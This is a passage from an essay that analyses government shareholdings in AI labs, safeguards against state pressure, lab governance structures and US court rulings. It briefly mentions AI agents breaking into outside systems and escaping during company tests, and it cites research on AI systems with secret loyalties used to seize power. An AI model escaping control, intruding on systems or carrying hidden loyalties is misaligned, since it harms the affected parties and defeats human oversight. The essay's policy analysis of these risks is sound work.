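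The distinction becomes less useful if the state can't get the same ability elsewhere. The Cairo Review predicts that the government's position will harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. A sole supplier's refusal would in effect decide what the army could do, which is much closer to the veto Hegseth objected to.

Anthropic accepts that a government should sometimes overrule a lab. On November 30 Amodei called for mandatory testing by public agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or deployment of models whose safeguards don't keep up with their abilities. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described one possible procedure in a reply quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The Commerce Department would submit an independent evaluator's assessment to support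 its request that a federal court block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill, including Calvin, thought it set far too high a bar for the government. Both sides accept that a lab should not always make the final decision on a release, but they disagree about how much officials should have to prove and to whom.

### Public ownership as a remedy

If investors distort labs' judgement, public ownership might correct it. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made this case on Schneier on Security in August 2026. They argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders set out to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but that market incentives then co-opted both companies. They proposed that, if the companies fail financially, the government should take them over and split each into a public laboratory, overseen by Congress, to develop the models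 and a regulated utility to run the computing centres. The models could then follow "democratic values rather than corporate profits", and the laboratories would not need repeated training runs to impress investors. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

The proposal would remove shareholders' influence over a release, but would turn the people who judge a model's safety into government employees. Unless a law protected them, a president who wanted a model released could put pressure on them more directly than on Amodei. Schneier and Sanders made their proposal conditional on a market failure that had not happened by early December. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale and was afterwards valued at about $1.3 trillion.

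Schneier and Sanders (2026) are much less enthusiastic about partial ownership. In June, they suggested in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that AI companies were willing to give up shares because they expected to gain more from favourable policies. Schneier and Sanders preferred energy taxes and publicly run AI. Their objection resembles the fear that a government with shares will regulate too gently, although they support more public control overall.

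Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend the shares themselves in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They argue that the debate is about whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public discussion. They note that governments in Europe and Asia own parts of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault, and that these holdings limit the movement of jobs abroad. But they criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with almost no public debate. By their own standard, a stake negotiated privately between a president and a chief executive would do little for democracy, and a passive stake would do even less.

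The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both public ownership and small public stakes. It predicts less innovation, more favouritism, a weaker position against foreign competitors, and political interference with what AI models may output. Favouritism and political interference matter most for safety judgements. If officials decide which companies prosper, executives will spend more effort pleasing them, and a lab that depends on their goodwill is less likely to tell them that a project is dangerous. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, argued that a stake in OpenAI would give politicians leverage over what its models produce.

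R Street cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that the board protected airlines at passengers' expense, and he helped to get it abolished. This is a good warning about agencies that become responsible for an industry's success, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since the United States kept a separate federal regulator for aircraft safety after it stopped setting fares. R Street accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a better way to deal with concerns about AI. It might not approve of a licensing law with the same published standard for every lab, but such a law would avoid some of the favouritism that R Street fears.

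### An early forecast of soft nationalisation

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis predicted that growing security concerns would drive the American government to try to control AI through soft nationalisation. They sorted the government's options into 13 groups, each ranging from mild measures to severe ones. They thought the state was unlikely to merge the leading labs into a single secret programme, the modern Manhattan Project that some people expected at the time, because this would be expensive, legally difficult and harmful to the country's technological lead.

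| Option described in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early government access to models | Voluntary, under the June order |
| A say over a lab's customers | Officials commented on OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 partners and chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 |
| A ban on use by groups of foreigners | Applied to two Anthropic models for 18 days |
| Minority shareholdings | Held in Intel and other suppliers, but not in a frontier lab |
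| Government representatives on labs' boards | None announced |
| Permission for large training runs | Not required |
| Complete takeover | Trump said in October that he would not do it |

The forecast was right about the general direction, since officials gained influence over who could use new models while the labs stayed private. It was less accurate about how the government would behave. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to avoid measures that held back American research, but the June restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Cheng and Katzke also mostly treated each measure as a way to meet a security need, and said little about officials using a security power to punish a company for rejecting a contract.

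The Cairo Review comes to a similar conclusion from later evidence. It describes the government moving from gathering information about models, to setting conditions on their use, to building them into classified military work. In its view, state control may grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It adds that each such response makes openly available models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear sudden intervention from Washington. If so, pressure meant to control a dangerous ability could move users to models that American officials cannot restrict.

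The term "soft nationalisation" is too broad because it covers ordinary supervision as well as near-total control. American banks and drug companies give officials extensive information and need permission for many decisions, but few people consider them nationalised. The number of controls on a lab is therefore a poor guide to its independence. A lab that must pass ten published tests may be freer to refuse an official's request than a lab with no legal duties whose only customer is the Pentagon.

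### Concentrated power

Some supporters of lab independence worry more about a government using AI against its own citizens than about mistakes. Leaders trying to seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems can do much of these people's work, a leader needs fewer of them, and a lab that can refuse to provide or adapt the systems is one of the remaining obstacles.

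*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, develops this argument. It identifies three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that outsiders can't detect, and exclusive access to abilities that would help someone take power. Any of these would be easier to arrange if a government could command every lab and no one in the labs could safely object. In a related warning quoted by R Street Institute, Greg Lukianoff of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression says that a government with a monopoly on advanced AI could both censor and "distort the production of knowledge itself".

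But a lab's executives could also seize power themselves, as Davidson and colleagues recognised. The signatories of the November statement fear something similar. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A lab with no outside supervision would be a dangerous protector of democracy, since its own staff might be the only people able to discover a secret loyalty in its models. The argument therefore supports both a lab's right to refuse the state and outside inspection of the lab.

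A single lab's refusal also does little to stop a government when other labs are willing to help, as the Pentagon's other suppliers were. Once a model is running on the military's own computers, the only refusals left may be those trained into it, and the appeals court treated such refusals as a ground for excluding Anthropic. A government may reasonably want weapons that do not refuse orders, but meeting that demand would remove a protection against unlawful orders.

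For these reasons, the power argument is more persuasive about the whole industry than about any one company. Citizens are safer if several labs can refuse government requests, and safer still if the law limits what officials may request. Because a chief executive can be replaced, bought or frightened, a lab's refusal is a poor substitute for courts and a legislature, though it may be a useful addition to them.

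### Two refusals

Suppose one lab refuses to let the military use its model in weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. Another refuses to let government testers examine a powerful model before its release. Many people would want to protect only the first lab, but to justify that they need a principle that doesn't depend on which lab they agree with.

| Principle | Refusing the military use | Refusing the safety test |
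|---|---|---|
| A company controls its own product | Protected | Protected |
| Elected governments decide about public danger | Not protected | Not protected |
| Either side may stop a risky use or release | Protected | Not protected |
| A company may decline to supply, but not to be checked | Protected | Not protected |

The first two principles treat the labs alike, so anyone who relies on either must accept both refusals or neither. If Anthropic may refuse the Pentagon simply because it owns Claude, a careless competitor may refuse a test because it owns its model. If the Pentagon may overrule Anthropic simply because voters elected the president, no lab may refuse a government request that concerns public danger.

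Under the third principle, the lab that refuses the military use stops something it considers dangerous, while the lab that refuses the test prevents anyone else from doing so. But it can be hard to tell which choice is riskier. The appeals court worried about a defence system that failed to engage, and soldiers could die if a refusal left them without protection from incoming missiles. The lab that refuses the test could also claim to be cautious, by arguing that thieves might steal the model from the testers. The White House made a similar argument in September when it asked labs to keep new models from British testers.

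The fourth principle avoids most of these disputes because it does not depend on who is more cautious. If a lab declines to supply a weapon, the government can still buy from someone else, whereas releasing an untested model exposes millions of people to a risk they haven't accepted. A lab worried about theft can ask for a more secure test, such as one on its own computers, but can't refuse testing altogether for that reason. The principle also covers models a lab uses only internally, since AI agents have broken into outside systems during companies' own tests.

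Under this principle, a government could end its contract with the first lab, but not punish the lab's other customers. It could delay the second lab's release until testing was complete, but not demand an unrelated concession in return for permission. On that basis, Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was wrong even if Anthropic had misjudged Claude's reliability. The June restriction is harder to judge because the government was entitled to check Fable 5 for a dangerous fault, but gave Anthropic very little time or explanation.

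The principle is least helpful when only one lab has an ability that the country urgently needs. Refusing to supply it would then endanger the public, much as releasing an untested model would. A government could reasonably claim the power to compel the lab in such an emergency, just as it can requisition a ship in wartime. The case for that power would depend on whether the emergency was real and there was no alternative to the lab, and an official who wanted the model would have a reason to exaggerate both.

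## Safeguards on the government's side

A government can limit its influence over AI labs by accepting restrictions before any dispute begins. That influence comes from control rights over the company, a financial interest in it, and official powers that don't depend on shares. Most proposed safeguards restrict only one of these.

### Giving up the votes

The simplest safeguard is for the government to take shares that carry no votes, though a shareholder without votes can still hold other control rights. When General Motors was restructured in 2009, a health care trust for its retired workers received 17.5% of the new company and no right to vote the shares. The trust could still choose one independent director, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009).

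Shares described as non-voting often have exceptions. In the bank rescue that began in 2008, the Treasury agreed not to vote its preferred shares, but *The U.S. Government as Control Shareholder of the Financial* points out that the Treasury kept a vote on mergers and new share issues. It could also nominate two directors if a bank fell behind on its dividends for six successive quarters. The same terms would matter more at an AI lab. Labs raise money by issuing shares repeatedly, so a vote on new issues would give officials a say in each round, and a lab that pays no dividends might soon have two government directors.

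If the government already owns ordinary shares, it can promise to vote them in proportion to everyone else's, so that its votes help neither the directors nor their opponents. Suppose it has 10 of a company's 100 votes, and the other shareholders vote 50 to 40 against a board proposal. Under an agreement like Intel's, which requires the government to vote with the board, its 10 votes would produce a tie. Under proportional voting, it would split them in the same ratio, and the proposal would lose by about 56 to 44.

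Neither method affects the government's financial interest. If the government held 5% of OpenAI in non-voting shares, a delay that cut the company's value by 10% would still cost it $4.26 billion. A non-voting stake also wouldn't limit any other official power. The Commerce Department could still require a licence for a model, the White House could ask for a slower release, and the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. Officials did all three in 2026 without owning a share in Anthropic or OpenAI.

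### An arm's-length manager

A government can also place its shares with a manager who follows a written mandate instead of ministers' instructions. When the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG, it received stock with 79.9% of the votes and profits. The Fed supervises banks and sets monetary policy, so it put the stock in a trust to avoid a conflict with those jobs. According to lecture slides published by ECGI, a corporate governance research network, the New York Fed did not intend to control how the trust voted.

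Britain used a company instead of a trust. UK Financial Investments, which the Treasury owned, managed the state's shares in rescued banks. It had its own board, a framework document and an investment mandate, according to *Principles of portfolio Governance* (2017) from UK Government Investments (UKGI). UKGI, the state holding company, absorbed UK Financial Investments in 2018 and took over the mandate.

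The mandate made interference more awkward, because a minister who wanted the banks run differently was supposed to change a document rather than just call the manager. Political pressure still affected the banks. In January 2012 Stephen Hester, the chief executive of Royal Bank of Scotland, gave up a bonus worth almost £1 million after politicians attacked it. The state owned more than 80% of the bank at the time, but Hester gave way to public criticism before any shareholder vote.

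A manager also collects inside information. UKGI's procedures included portfolio meetings two or four times a year, monthly reviews of each organisation's risks, and closer examinations by its board. A manager who watched an AI lab this closely would probably know about a new model months before its release. The mandate would have to limit what the manager could pass on to officials who might use it as leverage.

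A mandate could also forbid the manager from contacting safety officials about particular models, so that nobody would have the job of defending the share price when officials discuss a release.

### The rules for General Motors

In 2009 the US government became the majority owner of General Motors and tried to restrain itself with published principles. It would:

- sell its shares as soon as practicable;
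- set any conditions at the start;
- manage the stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner" after that; and
- vote only on core matters, such as electing directors and major transactions.

No government employee would sit on the board. The administration applied the same principles to AIG, Citigroup and Chrysler, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

Much of the political influence came before the hands-off period began. The administration forced out General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March, while it was a lender and not yet the majority owner. President Obama then required a new business plan and judged it viable before releasing about $30 billion. The US Treasury could appoint most of the first directors. As part of the restructuring, General Motors also committed to building a small car in an idle unionised factory, which would raise the American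 share of its production for the US market from about 66% to over 70%. This may have been a fair return for public money, but a passive investor would not have sought it.

Other controls came from the terms of the rescue and had little to do with the size of the stake. By early 2013 the government's holding had fallen to about 17.7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2013). The Treasury had by then dropped its restrictions on corporate jets and some reporting duties, but it still limited executives' pay, and a House committee held a hearing on the subject. If the Treasury can waive such a condition, it can offer the waiver in exchange for a change in company policy.

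A government's promise to be passive after buying shares in an AI lab isn't enough, because it could set conditions before the purchase. For example, it could buy the shares only if the lab agrees to let the military use its models for "all lawful uses", and then never vote those shares. A stronger safeguard would forbid the purchase agreement from including conditions on the release or use of models.

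### Caps and sale dates

The government kept its promise to leave General Motors. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report, the government started with 60.8% of the new company and sold its last shares in December 2013. The sales raised $10.4 billion less than the government had spent on the company.

A deadline for selling the government's shares ends both its votes and its financial interest, and a cap on the stake keeps both small until then. But a date known in advance gives officials a reason to delay bad news about the company until after the sale. A cap also needs to cover rights to buy more shares. Otherwise, a government with 5% of a lab and a warrant for another 10% could triple its holding during a dispute.

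Set dates for selling the government's shares suit a rescue better than a public wealth fund. The government never wanted to own a car company for the long term, whereas OpenAI and Sanders both propose funds that would hold assets and pay the public for many years. Such a fund could gradually replace its AI shares with other shares, but it would then lose its main attraction, a direct claim on AI profits.

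### Separate bodies for owning and regulating

Guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have long called for "clearly separating the state's ownership role from its regulatory role", as Bright Law's *Corporate governance and state-owned enterprises* summarises them. If different bodies do the two jobs, the officials who judge a model's safety aren't responsible for the developer's share price, and those who vote the state's shares can't use the threat of withholding a licence to influence the company.

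The OECD's current *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) warns that politicians may interfere in a company for their own reasons, or that the state may be so distant an owner that managers serve themselves. It also acknowledges friction inside government when a regulator acts against a state-controlled company.

The guidelines are not binding, and they cover only companies that a state controls, usually through a majority of the votes. Most of the American stakes would therefore fall outside them. A 5% stake in OpenAI would not normally count as control. A golden share might, depending on how much power it carries. Sanders's bill would give the government exactly half the votes, so the guidelines would apply only if the government's board seats and other rights gave it as much control as a majority would.

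To follow the OECD's advice, the US government would have to move its Intel shares out of the Commerce Department, which also issues export licences. But the president would still supervise both Commerce and the department that received the shares, and could use an export licence to win a concession from a company's directors.

### Norway's fund and equal stakes

Norway's oil fund, set up in 1990, now manages well over $2 trillion across thousands of companies worldwide and owns more than 2% of all European shares (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The $4.26 billion loss from a delay at OpenAI would be about 0.2% of a fund that size, but 10% of a fund that owned only OpenAI shares. The public would lose the same amount in both cases, but the manager of the larger fund would have much less reason to fight the delay.

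Norway's experience is a poor guide to an American AI fund, because Norway doesn't regulate most of the companies it invests in and could not speed up or block an American model. A US fund would concentrate on a few companies that the US government licenses, investigates and buys from. Zuckerman suspects that such a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. He also recalls that Trump speculated about buying TikTok with a national wealth fund when he ordered plans for one in 2025. Without a written mandate, a fund's purchases may follow a president's interests.

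Equal stakes are a more modest way of spreading the risk. If the government owns 5% of every lab, it gains nothing when a federal decision moves a customer from one to another. The stakes have to be equal as percentages, not in dollars. Suppose OpenAI is valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, and the government owns $40 billion of shares in each company. It would own 4.7% of OpenAI but 3.1% of Anthropic, and a decision that moved $10 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI would earn it about $160 million.

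Even if the government held the same percentage of each existing AI company, it would have no stake in a new competitor. If the shares carried votes, it would also have influence over rival companies at once. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* notes that American law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, because a shared director makes it easier for them to coordinate. Equal stakes are therefore safer if they are non-voting.

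### Authorisation, records and taxes

Requiring Congress to approve public stakes would make it harder for officials to use other powers to threaten a company into giving up shares. It would also answer the complaint from Wilkins and Tucker that the public had almost no chance to debate the stakes. The authorisation would have to be specific, because the government used the 2008 rescue programme to acquire stakes in five large companies, although Congress created it to support the financial system and ownership was not generally one of its goals. A law for AI could name the companies, cap the government's holding, set the voting rule and forbid officials to offer licences or contracts in return for shares.

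Published records, by contrast, restrict nothing directly. A register could show which official contacted a lab, when, what they asked for and what powers they had over the company. If one had existed in November, the public could have learned what Vance told Nvidia's directors. Security matters might need a delay before publication, and officials could avoid the register by sending messages through a friend or an investor. Publicity also does little against a president who makes his demands openly, as Trump did when he called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive.

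Taxing AI companies instead of owning shares in them would remove the government's control rights as a shareholder and leave it with only its usual interest in tax revenue, but officials would keep every power they used against Anthropic in 2026.

### The Sanders commission

Sanders's bill includes several of these safeguards, but it also intends the owner to use its votes. Of the commission's seven members, one would represent labour and another public safety or national security. Three would need experience in managing a large public fund or endowment, in AI, and in privacy. The remaining two would be the chair and vice-chair.

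The official summary describes the AI seat as one for "AI safety expertise", but the U.S. Senate bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems. A former sales executive who had spent years deploying a lab's products could qualify without having worked on safety, provided they had left the lab at least two years earlier. Members must sell any shares in AI companies and may not work for an AI company for five years after serving. These are sensible rules against personal gain, but they don't address the commission's own interest in the fund, which would pay its running costs.

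The limit of four members from one party doesn't reserve the other three seats for the opposition, so a president could fill them with sympathetic independents. The Senate majority leader would write the lists of candidates for four seats, and the House speaker would write them for three. If one party held both chambers and the presidency, its leaders would choose all the candidates.

The bill does not rank the commission's five goals, which include public safety and financial solvency. These two would usually be compatible, because a fund can stay solvent without earning the highest possible return. It could, for example, accept a six-month delay that cost a lab a tenth of its value. The goals would conflict if making a model safe required a pause long enough to bankrupt the lab. Congress could settle that case in advance by ranking safety first.

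The bill's disclosure rules have a gap. The commission's votes would be public, but its annual report on boardroom activity would cover positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, and another clause bars commissioners from those boards. Read literally, the report would have no one to cover, and the fund's actual representatives could press a chief executive in private without any record. The American Action Forum adds that other directors might change their positions because they fear government retribution, which voting records would not show.

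### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The bill would protect commissioners from dismissal without cause, in the same words Congress used for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. On June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the FTC's protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave no cause under the statute and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it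 for him. The FTC exercises that power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The justices overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of mangling the history and adopting an extremely broad definition of executive power. These may be good reasons to think the case was wrongly decided, but any new laws Congress writes have to comply with the ruling.

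The ruling doesn't settle whether Sanders's commission would exercise executive power. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some offices carry no executive power and declined to define the limits. The commission would not make rules, judge cases or sue companies, and its defenders could say that it would only do what any owner of half a company may do. But the majority also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The commission would use public property to pursue five goals set by Congress inside private companies, through its board representatives. Shareholders could not sue those representatives for pursuing the goals, an immunity that ordinary investors don't have.

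The history in the opinion does not help the commission either. Slaughter's side cited the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to buy back government debt. It is probably the closest early parallel to a commission managing a public fund. Roberts concluded that the president could remove all its members from that role, so the protection in Sanders's bill would probably fail.

If it did, the rest of the commission might survive, because in earlier cases the justices struck down only the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers intact. The president could then dismiss commissioners at will, while the commission kept half the votes in every large AI company. Replacements would still have to come from the congressional lists and win Senate approval, but the bill sets no quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present. A president could therefore fire the three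 members from outside his party, leave their seats empty, and let the other four run the fund without breaking the limit of four members per party.

*Slaughter* applies more strongly to an AI regulator, because a commission that could block a model's release would give binding orders to a private company, which is much closer to what the FTC does. Congress can still assign shareholding and regulation to separate agencies, but it probably can't stop the president from dismissing the heads of both.

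The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the justices upheld the protection for its governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI fund placed inside the Fed might not inherit that protection, because the exception rests on the Fed's resemblance to the early national banks, and voting shares in AI labs have nothing to do with monetary policy. Congress might still be tempted to put one there. A 2025 bill already proposed that the Fed host a commission to study a national wealth fund, "to provide independence", according to the Office of Congressman Morgan McGarvey's *Congressman Morgan McGarvey Introduces American Sovereign Wealth Fund Exploration Act of 2025* (2025), though a study commission has little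 power to fight over.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require quorums and supermajority votes, and notes that the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. If Sanders's commission needed five members present and five votes to act, four members of one party could not use the shares alone. But the commission would be unable to act if too many seats were empty. At a company where the government held half the votes, this could block any decision that needed a majority of all shares. Congress could avoid this by requiring the shares to be voted in proportion to everyone else's whenever the commission lacked a quorum, so that a president would gain no votes by emptying the commission.

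### The safeguards compared

The table shows how each safeguard affects the three channels when a government uses it alone.

| Safeguard | Votes, vetoes and inside information | Financial interest | Official powers unrelated to the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Closes votes, but other rights may remain | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Proportional voting | Neutralises votes, but other rights may remain | Leaves open | Leaves open |
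| Arm's-length manager with a mandate | Narrows, if the manager keeps information from officials | Leaves open, and may give it an advocate | Leaves open |
| Separate owner and regulator | Leaves open | Narrows its effect on safety decisions | Narrows, but the president supervises both |
| Equal percentage stakes | Leaves open, and extends to competitors | Removes the motive to favour one lab over another | Leaves open |
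| Cap and sale date | Narrows, then closes | Narrows, then closes | Leaves open |
| Authorisation by Congress | Depends on the law's terms | Depends on the law's terms | Narrows, if the law forbids trading favours for shares |
| Published contacts | Exposes some private pressure | Leaves open | Exposes some private pressure |
| Tax instead of shares | Closes | Narrows to an interest in tax revenue | Leaves open |

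## Safeguards inside the lab and in the courts

Company charters, contracts and judges can also protect a lab's safety judgements, but they protect some judgements better than others. A committee with the power to stop a release can resist an official who wants a risky model released quickly, but it can't help a lab release a model that the government is holding back.

### Public benefit corporations

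Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Directors of such a corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity. A director who turns down a government contract on safety grounds can therefore defend the lost income as part of the duty to balance these interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason.

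But a board that gives in to an official can say that it balanced the same interests differently, and the public can't sue over the result. Delaware law allows such suits only by stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A government with a 5% stake would qualify, and it could argue that the directors' refusal to supply the army endangers people and so goes against the company's public purpose.

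### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. On other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes. Owners of ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

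The trust doesn't run the company and can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If he agreed to a dangerous request, the trustees would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule him. That would be far too slow for a demand with a 90-minute deadline, like the one in June.

A government that bought 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the votes. Even if it bought all of them, the founders could outvote it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes two situations in which ordinary shareholders would gain influence. If the founders can't agree by majority on how to vote their share, its votes generally follow the split among the Class A votes, so the government's 5% of the shares would in effect carry 5% of the votes. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders'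 share. The trust would then keep its majority of the board, but Class A holders would decide the other matters.

The trustees also risk being removed. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told her that this makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A government shareholder could hardly overrule it without the founders' support. But officials could threaten measures so costly that founders and employees, whose wealth is in the company's shares, would turn against trustees who kept refusing the government's demands.

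Sanders's bill would change the arrangement by giving the government new shares in every class. Read literally, this means the government would get as much Class T stock as the trust holds. The trust could then elect most of the directors only if the government's commission agreed.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its promises to two states

The OpenAI Foundation has more power over its company than Anthropic's trust does. It alone appoints the company's directors. Its safety and security committee has what the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even when the model's risk is below the company's thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend every board meeting and receives the same information as the directors.

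To get its restructuring past California's attorney general, OpenAI also undertook to:

- give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors;
- pay for outside experts whom the attorney general hires to review such changes; and
- make senior managers available to the attorney general every quarter.

Neither side can end the agreement alone, and either can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. Delaware's attorney general required that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, hold no seat on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

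If the federal government owned 5% of OpenAI, it would therefore have no say in appointing directors. The memorandum describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so other stockholders may share the power to remove directors, but they couldn't choose the replacements. A federal official who wanted to weaken the committee would have to persuade OpenAI and would still face the attorneys general. These state officials can protect the lab from federal pressure, but only as long as they want to. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because it was hurting a share sale. An act of Congress such as Sanders's bill would also probably override the agreement.

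On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest". A director therefore couldn't vote for an unsafe release just to save a government contract. But a director could argue that a government ban would cripple OpenAI and with it the mission, so the official's threat could still affect the decision.

Outsiders know little about how the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that nobody at the company had resisted its requests for delay. However, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the escapes of OpenAI's agents before the July attack on Hugging Face, or whether it reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" decisions, so it could treat a military contract as ordinary business. In September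 the group found that OpenAI had not named a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that month, may fill that role.

Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard, doubt that such guardians can use their powers successfully. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors refused in 2021 to renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. The owner, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent. Similarly, OpenAI's non-profit directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Both boards had formal power, but people they depended on wouldn't accept their decisions. Government pressure might instead rally employees, as it did when some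 at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court.

### Criteria, reserved uses and outside assessors

If a lab publishes its release criteria in advance, an official who wants an exception has to ask the lab to break a public commitment. In California the lab may have a legal reason to refuse, because the state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its published framework. But OpenAI has two frameworks, and Not For Private Gain points out that the one OpenAI wrote for California is weaker. The stricter Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches "critical" abilities in areas such as cyberattack. The California framework omits this requirement, so OpenAI could abandon the promise without breaching the framework that the state enforces.

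Labs can also rewrite their criteria, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Officials could press a lab to make such a change without mentioning any particular model. A state law that fixed more of the criteria would make this harder. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to the state's AI safety law.

Criteria are less useful to a lab that wants to release a model over an official's objection. The lab can show that the model passed, as GPT-5.6 did by staying below OpenAI's critical threshold, but officials don't have to accept the lab's threshold.

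A contract clause that restricts how a model is used, like Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, means officials must negotiate before expanding that use. It also creates a record of what the lab refused and why. But a federal agency can usually end a contract for its own convenience, and the D.C. Circuit has allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier over such a refusal. The clause is also hard to enforce. Without access to models running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic probably couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was complying.

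Outside assessors could settle disputes about facts. The auditors in the September accord would work for the labs that hire them, and CAISI's testers work for the government. A charity, or a levy on the whole industry, could fund assessors independent of both. In June, such a group could have repeated Amazon's attack on Fable 5 and checked Anthropic's finding that older models could reproduce it. It couldn't have lifted the restriction, and officials might have refused to share classified evidence. The lab would also have to give the assessors access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company even if its competitors don't. In its California framework, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

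### What American law forbids

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets judges overturn a federal agency's final decision if it is arbitrary. The agency has to defend the decision with the reasons it gave at the time, and those have to be its real reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. The act doesn't cover decisions by the president personally, and a phone call normally doesn't count as a final decision. Congress also exempted export controls from this kind of review.

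The First Amendment also forbids officials to suppress speech by threatening someone other than the speaker. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban books, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The publishers sued and won, although the threats had gone to the distributor. The Supreme Court applied the same rule to New York's financial regulator in *Vullo*. A lab might use this rule if officials frightened its customers or its cloud provider into dropping it because of what it had said.

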